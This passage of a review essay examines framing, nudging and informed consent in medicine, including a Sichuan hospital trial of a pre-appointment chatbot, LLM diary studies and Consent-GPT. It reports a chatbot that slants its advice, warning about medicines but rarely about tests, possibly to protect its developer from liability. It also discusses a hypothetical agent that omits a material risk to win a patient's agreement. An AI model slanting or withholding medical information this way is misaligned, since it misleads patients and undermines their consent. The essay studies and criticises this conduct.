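In the second experiment, 332 people read both sentences, and only the order varied. 76% agreed when the suffering was mentioned last and 73% when the longer life was, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaving out one of the two facts seems to have mattered far more than their order.

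Inarimori and Maeda also conclude that calling the mother's death "natural" increased agreement, but their third experiment does not support this. Both versions contained the word "natural", and the difference in agreement between them (79% and 73%) was not statistically significant.

Participants were choosing for an imagined relative, and the researchers excluded people who thought the mother had a good chance of survival. Real families may think for longer or still hope for a recovery.

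The paper proposes three limits on selective phrasing. A doctor may omit a relevant fact only if including it would probably mislead, may not use emphasis to misrepresent the patient's condition, and must act in the patient's interests rather than for other reasons, such as freeing up staff. The rule on omission seems too permissive. Its main example is a family that overestimates how often resuscitation works, perhaps because of television dramas. A doctor could correct that belief by explaining how unlikely success is. Leaving out the small chance of survival would not correct the belief, and it would make the family's decision easier to steer.

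### What intensive-care doctors think of nudging

*Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* (Soled, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 54 intensive-care doctors at three Boston hospitals. Many considered nudging a natural part of talking to patients, and some considered it a duty. One said "I think it's unethical not to do it", arguing that a doctor who only lists the options leaves a distressed family without help. Others thought nudges could reduce a family's guilt or counteract a bias, such as a tendency to choose the most aggressive treatment without picturing what it involves.

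Most of the doctors also had ethical worries. One called nudging "a little manipulative" and thought doctors should state their opinions openly. Several said that families who already distrusted hospitals would resist being pushed, and one pointed out that doctors tend to rate a patient's quality of life lower than the patient or family does. A doctor who nudges a family towards the "right" choice may therefore have misjudged what the patient's life is like.

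Many of the doctors thought nudging was less appropriate when there was no clearly better option. That counts against nudging in many aneurysm cases, and in Ruth's. Nudging is easier to defend for the knee injury, where trials show that surgery adds little, but a doctor could tell the patient about the trials instead.

Soled and colleagues do not count an open recommendation as a nudge, but Inarimori and Maeda use a broader definition that includes it. The difference matters because a patient can question an open recommendation, while the word "damage" may sway her without her noticing.

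### Can a nudged patient give valid consent?

Philosophers usually discuss a narrower case, in which two descriptions are logically equivalent. More patients agree to an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. Director (2024), in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, argues that a patient who agrees after hearing the 90% figure has given valid consent. The doctor has not lied to her or threatened her, and has not withheld any information about the operation, since each figure implies the other.

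Director's most persuasive argument is that treating her consent as invalid would allow paternalism on a large scale. People often make serious choices for trivial reasons. A waiter can't refuse to bring a diner the salad she ordered just because she would have ordered the steak if he had mentioned it first. Competent adults are entitled to be inconsistent, and if inconsistency invalidated their consent, doctors could override many of their decisions.

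Chwang (2015), in *Consent's Been Framed*, starts from the accepted rule that a patient who doesn't know the risks of an operation has not validly agreed to it. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how dangerous cycling is, but medicine is stricter because the stakes are high and doctors know far more than their patients. Chwang argues that both reasons apply equally to framing. If a patient would refuse the same operation on hearing the same odds in different words, the doctor learns little from her agreement about what she wants, just as if she had not known the odds.

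Each argument has a weak point. Director's argument assumes a doctor who knows what the patient wants and frames the facts to help her get it. An LLM that gives different advice depending on who describes the case does not meet that condition. Chwang's comparison of framing effects with ignorance works best if doctors can cure both, and it is uncertain whether they can cure framing effects. Chwang allows that an honest effort to remove the effect might be enough, just as a careful explanation might be enough even if the patient fails to understand it. That seems a fair standard, since a stricter one might invalidate nearly everyone's consent.

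Director's argument that framing does not deceive is also limited, because it depends on each description already containing the other. "Damage to the knee's cartilage cushion" suggests something that a neutral description does not, and the sentences about suffering and longer life state different facts, so the argument applies to neither case. It also would not apply to an agent that told Ruth only about strokes.

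*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (Kiener, 2021) offers a test that fits such cases better, under which a nudge invalidates consent if the doctor could not justify it to the patient. In one of Kiener's examples, a woman with early cervical cancer refuses to believe a black doctor, so the team asks a white nurse from her religious community to tell her to take the evidence seriously. She does not know why they chose him, but Kiener considers her consent valid because the nurse only gets her to look at the evidence, and she then weighs it and decides for herself.

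An agent could justify to Ruth its decision to put bleeding first because she climbs ladders, but it could hardly justify choosing an alarming word on the grounds that alarmed patients accept treatment more often. The test requires the agent to justify its choice, not just admit it, so a line in the terms of use saying that the agent may influence patients would not be enough.

### If no wording is neutral

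Defenders of nudging reply that doctors cannot avoid it, because they have to choose the words and their order, and any choice may push the patient one way. Director concludes that a doctor who has to push should push towards what is good for the patient.

Director considers an objection about a man on a crowded train. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not excuse him for deliberately bumping a job rival out of the door. Director replies that the example shows only that people should not nudge others into harm. But it also shows that being unable to avoid all influence does not entitle someone to use as much as they like.

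The DNAR experiments suggest that some wordings influence people much less than others. A doctor who cannot find perfectly neutral words can still mention both the benefit and the harm. The patient's good is also no guide when the good option depends on her values, as it does with many aneurysms. In those cases, an agent should help the patient work out what she wants before it recommends anything.

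This matters more when many clinics use the same LLM. Doctors have different habits of speech, so their slants may partly cancel out across a population. If thousands of clinics used one model, and it favored coiling whenever a patient was speaking, it would push all their patients in the same direction.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to state each risk in both positive and negative terms, as AHRQ advises, and to describe harms alongside benefits. Ruth's explanation might read: "Without the pill, 5 in 100 people like you have a stroke this year and 95 do not. With it, 2 have a stroke and 98 do not. The pill causes a serious bleed in 1 in 100, and 99 have none."

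Director and Chwang both object that patients may still be swayed by whichever form comes first. The second DNAR experiment suggests that the effect of order may be small, but this evidence is indirect because the experiment paired a benefit with a harm instead of giving one number in two forms. Its results are also compatible with a moderate effect. Two-sided wording is still worth using because it gives patients information they would otherwise have to work out, and it adds only one line of text.

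Patients could also do some of the balancing themselves. Chwang cites a study in which framing effects on medical decisions disappeared after people listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option and the information that mattered most to them. An agent could easily ask for such a list and point out anything important that was missing. Chwang also suggests explaining framing effects to patients, but Director doubts this would work and cites the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who concluded that there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases removes them.

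Separating the facts from the style would improve the Oxford menu of doctors. It could also keep a patient's tone from affecting the facts, if a program listed the options and risks from the record alone. This should make the advice more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In the aneurysm study, ChatGPT and Gemini recommended treatment more often than the specialists did when given the impersonal clinical summary. For Gemini, that tendency was no longer clear when the patient spoke.

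Hospitals could extend the paired test for stereotyping to tone by giving an agent the same case in several tones and repeating each version to measure random variation. They should compare the risks the agent states as well as its recommendations.

A last possibility is to ask patients how much they want to be influenced. *Choosing how to decide* (Abernethy, 2026) proposes that patients facing end-of-life decisions first receive neutral information, then choose either more information alone or active guidance, which might include a recommendation or questions about their values. They could change their minds at any time. Abernethy argues that guidance does not wrong a patient who has agreed to it, much as consent to an operation covers the individual cuts.

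This resembles Zohny and colleagues' menu of doctors, but with stricter conditions. The clinician must already know the patient well and have her trust, give reasons for any recommendation, and aim for what fits her values. An agent that met Ruth this morning could not already know her well. Abernethy also acknowledges that patients may choose guidance because they defer to doctors or don't want to seem difficult. Patients might worry less about offending a program, though they could defer to it just as much.

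Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 people in the UK whether they consented to being nudged, then made donating to charity the default for all of them. The default was as effective on people who had refused as on those who had consented. A clinic that gives patients this choice would have to change what the agent does when they decline, because refusing would not by itself make them less susceptible to the nudge.

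## A Chinese hospital trial: AI advice before the appointment

People who chose an injection for an imaginary knee injury were making a hypothetical choice. To learn whether an LLM's explanations change real treatment, researchers have to give some patients access to one and see what their doctors order. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Directional AI Advice*, at a large public hospital in Sichuan, in south-west China. For a month from 2 June 2025, they offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients before their appointments. The chatbot tended to warn about medicines and encourage tests, and patients with access to it got fewer prescriptions and more tests.

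Patients in China book specialists directly, without a family doctor to advise them first, and visits at this hospital last about nine minutes. The patients were 45 years old on average, and 44% were farmers. They typed their symptoms or questions into a chatbot, which a startup had adapted from a general-purpose LLM, and it tailored its reply to what they wrote. Chen and colleagues do not name the LLM or describe any link between the chatbot and patients' records.

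### Random doctors, then random patients

The researchers filed a plan for the trial in a public registry before it began. They randomly split the hospital's outpatient doctors into two groups. Of the 179 who saw outpatients during the trial, 117 were "exposed" doctors, who would see some patients with access to the chatbot, and 62 would see no patients with access. Each time a patient booked online with an exposed doctor, a second random draw decided whether the patient got a link to the chatbot.

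| Group | Doctor | Chatbot offered | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Exposed | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | Exposed | No | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | No | 6,010 |

Comparing the treatment and control groups shows the effect of access to the chatbot. Both groups saw the same doctors, so a difference between the groups can't come from one doctor prescribing more than another.

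Comparing the control group with the unexposed doctors' patients shows whether the exposed doctors changed how they treated everyone. For example, the exposed doctors might prescribe fewer antibiotics to all their patients after a few had questioned their prescriptions. The treatment and control groups would then look alike, and researchers comparing only those two groups would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

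### What the chatbot said

Patients used the chatbot before 998 (17%) of the 5,828 visits for which they had access. Most conversations consisted of one message and one reply, and two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. The researchers used GPT-4o to label whether each reply recommended tests or medicines and whether it raised a caution about them.

| Topic | Replies that mention it | Recommends, no caution | Recommends with caution | Caution only | Neither |
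|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| General medicines | 58.9% | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% | 5.3% |
| Antibiotics | 18.2% | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 4.6% |

The last four columns show shares of the replies that mention each topic. Overall, the chatbot attached cautions to 69.7% of its mentions of general medicines, 90.8% for traditional Chinese medicine and 87.6% for antibiotics, but only 3.3% for tests.

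The chatbot usually brought up tests and general medicines itself. It mentioned each in more than half of its replies, while patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages and general medicines in 11.4%.

The labelling rules exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Listing tests and their purposes counted as recommending them, but telling a patient to ask the doctor about a medicine did not. Saying that a medicine would not work counted as a caution, so a reply that correctly told a patient antibiotics have no effect on a tooth cavity was labelled cautionary. The chatbot also recommended general medicines in 63% of its mentions of them, usually with a warning, so "steering away from medication" describes its advice on antibiotics better than its advice on painkillers.

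Still, labelling rules are very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 3.3% and 87.6%. Tests can cause false alarms and lead to further procedures, and a balanced adviser would mention these risks more often.

### Fewer prescriptions, more tests

The hospital's records show what happened at the visits. The confidence intervals below are approximate and come from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome of the visit | Average, both groups | Change with access (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
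|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −5.8 to −3.4 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −3.6 to −0.8 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −2.7 to −0.3 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +1.1 to +4.3 |
| Another visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −2.6 to +0.2 |

Total spending did not clearly change, though the data are compatible with a rise or fall of about 7%. Patients with access spent about 7 yuan less on medicines and 6 yuan more on tests, out of an average of 206 yuan per visit.

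Some patients came more than once and could have access for one visit but not another. When Chen and colleagues counted only each patient's first visit, prescribing fell by 3.7 points and testing rose by 3.6, but the fall in antibiotics was no longer clear.

### From patients offered the chatbot to patients who used it

The 4.6-point fall is an average over everyone who got the link, and 83% of them ignored it. To estimate the effect on users, the researchers in essence divided by the share who used the chatbot. The reasoning starts from this identity:

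effect of the offer = (share who used it × effect on users) + (share who did not × effect on non-users)

If the offer did nothing to people who ignored it, the second term is zero:

4.6 = 0.171 × effect on users, so the effect on users = 4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 points

For every 1,000 visits with access to the chatbot, 171 patients would use it and about 46 fewer visits would end with a prescription. If all 46 were among the 171 users, 27% of users would have gone without a prescription they would otherwise have received. By the same calculation, testing would have risen by about 16 percentage points among users.

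The assumption that non-users were unaffected may be wrong. The hospital also sent patients with access a separate message urging them to use the tool. Under the registered plan, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), the treatment group would get prompts to learn about their conditions and prepare for their visits. Patients who ignored the link might still have written down questions or asked a different chatbot. If the offer lowered prescribing among non-users by only 1 point, the effect on users would be (4.6 − 0.829 × 1) / 0.171, or about 22 points.

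An effect of 27 points is also surprisingly large for a tool that most users consulted only once. The 4.6-point figure is more reliable because it needs no assumption about non-users. The 27-point figure applies only to people who choose to use such a tool when offered it. In this trial, those people were more often young, male and employed, so the figure doesn't predict what would happen if every patient used one.

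### How patients bring the advice into the room

Hospital records can't show what patients said to their doctors. For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep a diary of their LLM use and medical visits for four weeks, then interviewed them. The patients used whichever LLMs they liked, most often Doubao, a popular Chinese assistant.

Some patients asked for tests or examinations that an LLM had suggested. One woman with an ovarian cyst usually had an ultrasound and one blood test at her check-ups. An LLM also suggested hormone tests, and she came to think they were "more suitable and necessary" for her. Requests like hers could explain part of the rise in testing in Sichuan.

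Others used an LLM's answers to bargain over treatment. When a doctor recommended light and ozone therapy for a vaginal infection, one woman asked an LLM and got the answer that one seven-day round was enough and more could cause damage. She decided to stop after one round and ask for medication if the doctor wanted more, and her doctor agreed that this was reasonable. Another woman was told she had to schedule surgery that day or lose the bed, but she insisted on time to consult an LLM and her family. Consent has to be voluntary, and the LLM may have helped her resist pressure to decide at once.

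Eighteen of the 25 patients also said an LLM had helped them describe their condition clearly. One woman with an ear problem learned the typical signs of a middle-ear infection from an LLM and concluded that she had one. Her doctor asked whether she was sure she had heard a popping sound. When she said yes, he looked again and confirmed the infection.

The LLM seems to have helped in her case, but a patient who has just read a list of typical symptoms may also report ones she barely noticed. Cao and colleagues warn that an LLM's mistaken guess could lead a patient to stress irrelevant details and omit important ones. The doctor has little time to discover this in a nine-minute visit. The researchers call patients' new confidence "fragile agency" because patients can now challenge a doctor but often can't tell when the LLM is wrong.

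The diaries show what can happen but not how often. The participants were 25 years old on average, nearly all had degrees, and all had used LLMs before. The researchers excluded ten people whose diaries were too brief or off topic. Those people may have found LLMs less useful.

### Which doctors changed their practice

In the Sichuan trial, the effect of chatbot access depended heavily on the doctor. The researchers surveyed the doctors afterwards and compared the effect among those with different attitudes.

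| Doctors' answer | Change in prescribing | Change in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' outside medical knowledge is "very helpful" | −10.4 points | +9.4 points |
| Any less positive answer | −3.5 points | +0.7 points |
| Strongly agree that patients should closely follow recommendations | −3.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Any other answer | −6.8 points | +4.6 points |

Chen and colleagues describe the effects as largely absent among doctors who stress their own authority. That description fits the results for testing, but prescribing still fell by about 3 points among these doctors. The doctors also answered after the trial, so their experience with patients who had used the chatbot may have influenced their answers.

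The table shows that doctors who welcomed patients' knowledge ordered most of the extra tests, probably because patients requested them. This is evidence against another explanation, that doctors ordered the tests to protect themselves against complaints from better-informed patients.

Prescribing of traditional Chinese medicine and antibiotics fell mainly among doctors who had prescribed more of them than most of their department before the trial. Antibiotic prescribing fell by about 2.2 points among these doctors and 0.3 points among the rest.

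The chatbot did not change how doctors treated other patients. The control and unexposed groups got similar treatment, and the exposed doctors' practice matched that of the unexposed doctors again as soon as the trial ended. But only about one in twelve of the exposed doctors' visits in the trial involved someone who had used the chatbot. Doctors might learn more from AI advice if half their patients arrived with it.

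The change in patients' behavior may have lasted longer. Between October and December, those who had been offered the chatbot at their first visit were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test at each visit, though this difference could be due to chance. Their prescriptions had returned to normal.

### Clearer patients, less willing to comply

The trial's evidence on trust comes from surveys and is much weaker than its evidence on treatment. Only 13% of patients answered, and those with access to the chatbot were less likely to reply. Of the respondents with access, 83.3% were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of those without. This difference was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract states that access reduced satisfaction.

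The evidence on compliance is stronger. About 90% of patients without access to the AI intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 84.5% of patients with access. After adjusting for patients' characteristics and their doctor, the gap was 4.1 percentage points and unlikely to be due to chance. Patients with access were also somewhat less likely to say that communication had gone very smoothly.

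The records show no clear difference between patients with and without access to the AI in whether they bought prescribed medicines or had the tests their doctors ordered. Patients with access may have felt freer to disagree without acting on it, or they may have acted on their disagreement in ways the records miss, such as not taking tablets they had bought.

Of the exposed doctors, 24.8% (27 people) said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% (12 people) of the unexposed doctors. A larger share of the exposed doctors also reported smooth communication, but a smaller share called their patients very compliant. Only 171 doctors answered, and most of the exposed doctors' patients had not used the chatbot, so these differences are merely suggestive.

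Patients and doctors may have disagreed because they wanted different things from the visit. A doctor with nine minutes benefits from a concise list of symptoms, while a patient who read a full explanation the night before may expect the doctor to discuss it and feel dismissed otherwise.

Two other trials that Chen and colleagues cite support this idea. In one, a chatbot helped nurses at a hospital reception. In the other, a chatbot took patients' histories before they saw a specialist. Patients were more satisfied in both. A chatbot that passes information to the staff may raise satisfaction because the doctor or nurse starts from the same information as the patient.

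This loss of trust also differs from the effect of labelling a message as AI-written, which lowers trust in the message. Patients in this trial seem to have liked the AI's advice and become less willing to follow their doctor. Of the users who answered the survey, 84% called the AI's advice very helpful.

### Did fear of lawsuits shape the advice?

Chen and colleagues argue that developers' concern about legal liability explains the slant. A developer may be sued if its LLM recommends a medicine that harms someone, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test.

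They cite OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. The version in force during the trial lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" as a goal, which OpenAI kept in the October version. It also tells models to offer medical information without the "definitive advice" that a licensed professional should give.

These rules show that one developer has a legal motive, but not that this motive caused the slant. The paper doesn't say whether the hospital's chatbot used an OpenAI model, and the rule on medical advice doesn't distinguish between tests and medicines. In OpenAI's example of a good answer, a user gets dizzy on standing up, and the model explains the likely cause and when to see a doctor without recommending a test. The same document lists preventing serious harm to users as a goal, which is a reason for caution about medicines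 even if nobody could sue.

The researchers' best evidence comes from sending the same opening messages to six other LLMs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, but for medicines the rate ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues reason that the models would not differ so much if medical evidence alone determined their caution, so the strength of the caution must reflect design choices.

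That argument shows that developers influence how much a model warns, but not that lawsuits are the reason. GPT-4o recommended medicines much more freely than GPT-5.5, even though both come from the same company, with the same legal exposure. Part of GPT-4o's high score came from phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe", which the labelling counted as recommendations. The registered plan lists tests and prescriptions among the outcomes but doesn't mention slanted advice or liability, so the legal explanation probably came later.

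Ordinary medical caution could produce much of the same pattern. The chatbot had not examined the patient, who would see a doctor the next day. Bad advice about medicines is also more dangerous than bad advice about scans, because a patient can take a leftover antibiotic that evening but usually needs a doctor to order a scan. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found that 97% of 908 replies from four LLMs advised seeing a professional, and that the advice became firmer as cases became more urgent. Either medical caution or a company's worry about lawsuits could explain that result.

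Regulation may also have contributed. Chinese rules prohibit AI-generated prescriptions, according to *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, so a startup working with a Chinese hospital had good reason to avoid anything resembling one. But this prohibition can't explain why American models showed the same contrast between tests and medicines.

An LLM's task also affects its recommendations. UNSW (2025) describes a study in which ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu, diagnosed and treated simulated patients with asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous type of chest pain. It recommended unnecessary lab tests in 91.9% of consultations and inappropriate medicines in 57.8%. So an LLM can recommend medicines too readily when its task is to treat the patient. Like the hospital's chatbot, ERNIE Bot also recommended tests readily.

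For now, liability is a plausible partial cause. A direct test would run one model with and without the liability rules and have doctors judge the advice without knowing which version produced it.

Whatever the cause, a default like this can reach many patients. Ant Health, whose app AQ several of the diary-keepers used, reports more than 10 million consultations a day, according to China Daily. If Ruth asked such an app about her pill the night before her appointment, it might warn her about bleeding but not mention how much the pill lowers her risk of a stroke. A company that slanted its advice this way to protect itself could not even claim, as a paternalist would, that it was acting for her own good.

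Hospitals can change these defaults, because OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models override the rule on medical advice. A hospital could instead tell its chatbot to give the main benefits and harms of every test and medicine it mentions, and to suggest questions for the doctor.

### Is less prescribing better?

Doctors in China have long prescribed too many antibiotics, which helps bacteria become resistant, and the evidence for many traditional medicines is weak. Prescriptions for both fell mainly among the heaviest prescribers, so some of the prescriptions avoided were probably unnecessary.

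But the drop in visits with any prescription (4.6 points) was larger than the combined drops for antibiotics and traditional medicine (3.7 points), so some patients must have gone without other medicines. About a quarter of the exposed doctors were psychiatrists, and a patient with severe depression who leaves without medication could come to serious harm. Chen and colleagues do not report results by specialty, and nobody judged whether individual prescriptions were appropriate.

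The trial's only measure of health was whether patients came back to the same hospital within two weeks. Slightly fewer did, but those who stayed away may have recovered, gone elsewhere or given up. The extra tests may have found illnesses early or caused needless worry. Chen and colleagues reasonably decline to say whether patients were better off overall.

Lower compliance is just as hard to judge, because the survey didn't separate informed choices from uninformed ones. It counted a patient who refuses an antibiotic because she has learned that it doesn't work on viruses as failing to "fully comply", along with one who stops a heart medicine after reading about its side effects but not what it prevents.

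Consent is valid only if patients can say no. If 90% of patients intend to follow every instruction after a nine-minute visit, some may be deferring to the doctor. The trial did not test whether patients with access to the chatbot understood their options better, so we can't tell whether they were more independent or had only started deferring to the chatbot.

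## Consent-GPT and the trials of AI-assisted consent

The Sichuan chatbot advised patients before their appointments, but doctors still had to obtain consent for any treatment that needed it. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) considered letting an LLM do part of that job. Two of them, Jemima Allen and Dominic Wilkinson, also co-wrote the Oxford proposal for AI doctors with different styles.

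### An app in place of a junior doctor

Patients usually have two conversations before an operation. In the first, they discuss the options and their values with the surgeon and decide, in principle, to go ahead. In the second, someone explains the details and risks, answers questions and asks them to sign a consent form. In Britain's National Health Service, that person is often a junior doctor who won't perform the operation. Allen and colleagues suggest that an LLM could hold the second conversation instead.

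Their invented patient, Jane, has three children and wants a tubal ligation, an operation that permanently prevents pregnancy by blocking, tying or cutting the fallopian tubes. She gets a link to an app and can ask it questions at home in the weeks before surgery. The app sends a transcript to her and her doctor, and refers any concern it can't settle to the doctor. On the day of the operation, the doctor briefly confirms the information and her consent.

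In the sample conversation, the app's first explanation covers bleeding, infection, damage to nearby organs, the chance of pregnancy and alternatives such as vasectomy, but not pain. The app tells Jane to expect some pain during recovery only after she complains about the omission. A junior doctor could easily leave out the same thing, but the transcript would at least let the surgeon notice the omission.

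The main argument for the app is that the present system works badly. In one survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among Irish surgical interns, 57% said no senior colleague had ever formally explained the procedure to them, and 73.3% had always taken consent unsupervised. Patients often sign on the morning of surgery, when it is hard to back out. An app could give Jane weeks to think and would not hurry her.

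The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, lets surgeons delegate consent only to someone who knows the procedure and its alternatives, can discuss them with the patient, feels competent to do so, and will ask for help when necessary. The surgeon remains responsible. An LLM might know more than a new intern, but Allen and colleagues concede that it could not assess its own abilities as a person can. Some courts do not allow delegation at all. In *Shinal v. Toms*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that a neurosurgeon could not leave the explanation to his physician's assistant, and the same rule would very likely prevent him from leaving it to an app.

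Allen and colleagues answer most objections by comparing the app with a junior doctor. LLMs hallucinate, but junior doctors also make mistakes, and those mistakes aren't recorded. Patients may tap through an app without reading, as they do with online terms of use, but the app could ask questions to check that they are paying attention. On privacy, they argue that hospitals could protect transcripts like any other medical record. This seems to overlook that a transcript can hold things a record normally doesn't. In the sample transcript, Jane tells the app that she is unsure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner.

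"Consent-GPT: is it ethical to delegate procedural consent to conversational AI?" concludes that an LLM would probably be better at obtaining consent than junior doctors under the same conditions, and that doctors might be obliged to use one if evidence confirmed this. But it compares a well-designed imaginary app with real, overworked interns. A hospital could also train the interns, hold the consent conversation a week earlier or have the surgeon do it.

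There was also little direct evidence. The paper's list of studies still to be done includes one comparing patients' understanding after talking to an LLM or a junior doctor. Its most striking figure, that an AI tool completed consent 11 days faster than people did, comes from Gia, a chatbot built for consent to genetic research. *Augmenting research consent* (Allen, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier research-consent chatbot, apparently Gia, that chose from fixed responses rather than generating its own.

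### Would people accept it?

Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, asked 376 UK adults about Robin, an imaginary patient about to have gallbladder surgery. Everyone read the same conversation, written by GPT-4, but the researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that Robin had talked with the surgeon, a junior doctor or Consent-GPT. In every version, the surgeon checked the paperwork before operating.

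| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 97.6% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Would be satisfied with the process | 96.8% | 93.1% | 59.5% |
| Suing is justified after a complication Robin had heard about (median, 0 to 100) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Suing is justified after a complication nobody had mentioned (median, 0 to 100) | 75 | 71 | 81 |

Most people thought consent through the app was valid, but far fewer would have been happy with it. Participants were somewhat more willing to support suing the hospital when the app was involved. Whether Robin had heard about the complication mattered far more, changing the median by more than 60 points. Suing the hospital was the study's only measure of blame, so the results don't show whether people would blame the surgeon or the software company.

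The groups differed in more than the label. Robin talked with the surgeon or junior doctor in person for ten minutes on the morning of surgery, whereas in the app version Robin could use it online for two weeks. Some participants may have disliked the lack of a face-to-face meeting more than the AI. One wrote that a doctor in the room might have noticed from Robin's body language that there were more questions to ask. But Robin had much more time with the app, and participants still liked it less.

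The high validity ratings are weak evidence that such consent would be valid, though they are more useful for predicting complaints. Nearly everyone also accepted consent based on a ten-minute talk with a junior doctor on the morning of the operation, even though the researchers warn that such haste can undermine consent. They cite earlier work suggesting that the public cares more about whether a person is able to decide than about whether she is well informed.

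### The risks that matter to this patient

British courts once largely let doctors decide what to tell patients. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court replaced that approach with a test based on the patient.

Nadine Montgomery was short and had diabetes. Women with diabetes tend to have larger babies, whose shoulders can get stuck during birth, a serious complication. Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* reports that her doctor didn't tell her about the 9–10% risk of this, because most women who heard about it chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests. Her son's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The Law Gazette reports that the judges unanimously found that the doctor should have discussed both the risk and the option of a caesarean.

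Under the court's test, a doctor must disclose "material" risks. Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Montgomery casenote* (2016) explains that a risk is material in either of two situations:

- a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it
- the doctor knows, or should reasonably know, that this particular patient would be likely to do so

According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*, the doctor can't settle the matter with a percentage and has to talk with the patient to find out what she cares about.

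Montgomery's case shows why this test calls for tailoring. A standard leaflet about childbirth would have told her little about a risk that came from her diabetes and build. An agent that read her record could have found both facts and warned her of the risk without being asked.

If its designers wanted fewer caesareans, the same agent could also have used her record to work out that this risk might change her mind, then left it out, as her doctor did. She would then have agreed to a vaginal birth without knowing the main reason to refuse. So an agent may add a risk for a particular patient, explain it differently or mention it earlier, but it must not leave out a material risk to spare her feelings or win her agreement.

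Montgomery won damages for negligence, and the court did not have to decide whether her consent was legally void. But a signature gives a doctor little protection if the patient never heard about a material risk. Ethically, Montgomery's agreement was not informed on the point that mattered most.

An app could also increase what a surgeon is expected to know. Suppose Jane tells Consent-GPT that she sings for a living, and the surgeon receives the transcript. The breathing tube for a general anaesthetic can, rarely, damage the voice, a risk many patients would hardly worry about. A court might well decide that the surgeon should have known about Jane's remark, even if the surgeon never read that far.

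### Withholding a risk, and not wanting to know

The court allowed a narrow "therapeutic exception". According to Serjeants' Inn Chambers, a doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, or in an emergency when the patient is unconscious. The judges warned doctors not to abuse the exception. Expecting Montgomery to make what her doctor saw as a worse choice was not a good enough reason to withhold information. A patient's ordinary fear can hardly be enough either, because the risks that frighten people most are often the ones that matter most to their decision.

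An agent should not use this exception. Someone must judge that the information itself would do serious harm and be ready to defend that judgement. A guess that a patient is anxious, based on her late-night messages, is not nearly enough. If an agent sees signs that she may be in danger, it should alert a doctor.

The judges also accepted that a doctor need not discuss the risks with a patient who makes clear that she doesn't want to hear about them. This is very different from the therapeutic exception, because the patient makes the choice.

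Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, suggest that patients could tell an LLM how directly they want to hear about a diagnosis and how far to involve their families. This would respect a patient's wish not to know. But they also consider default settings based on regional and demographic patterns, which the LLM would adjust as it learned about the patient. In some cultures, doctors often avoid naming a serious illness. A default based on that custom could keep a diagnosis from a patient who wants to hear it and might never realise the setting could be changed.

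Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* that AI should not infer a patient's values from demographic data. That seems the better rule for deciding what to withhold. An app can instead ask everyone the same opening question.

If Jane taps "Don't tell me", though, the app should ask whether she wants to avoid the percentages, the rare complications or the whole subject. It should also let her change her mind, and it should tell the surgeon what she declined to hear. She would still need to know what the operation does and that it carries serious risks, or it would be unclear what she had agreed to.

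### What the trials measured

*Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies. Eighteen tested LLMs' answers to common patient questions, ten examined consent documents that LLMs had written or rewritten, and only five had people use AI in the consent process itself.

The reviewers count three randomised trials in their text but mark four in their table. The fourth is a 2021 American trial that predates ChatGPT, and they give no separate results for it. They also describe one AI-written document as 15% better than the original, while their table gives it the lower score. Their search ended in February 2025, so it missed *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* (Busch, Kaibel and colleagues, 2025), a German randomised study of patients awaiting CT scans.

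| Procedure and model | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasectomy, GPT-4 | Patient's understanding, as rated by the clinician | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Vasectomy, GPT-4 | Length of consultation | 7.7 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Knee replacement, ChatGPT | Anxiety after the consent process, from 0 to 21 | 10.5 | 12.8 |
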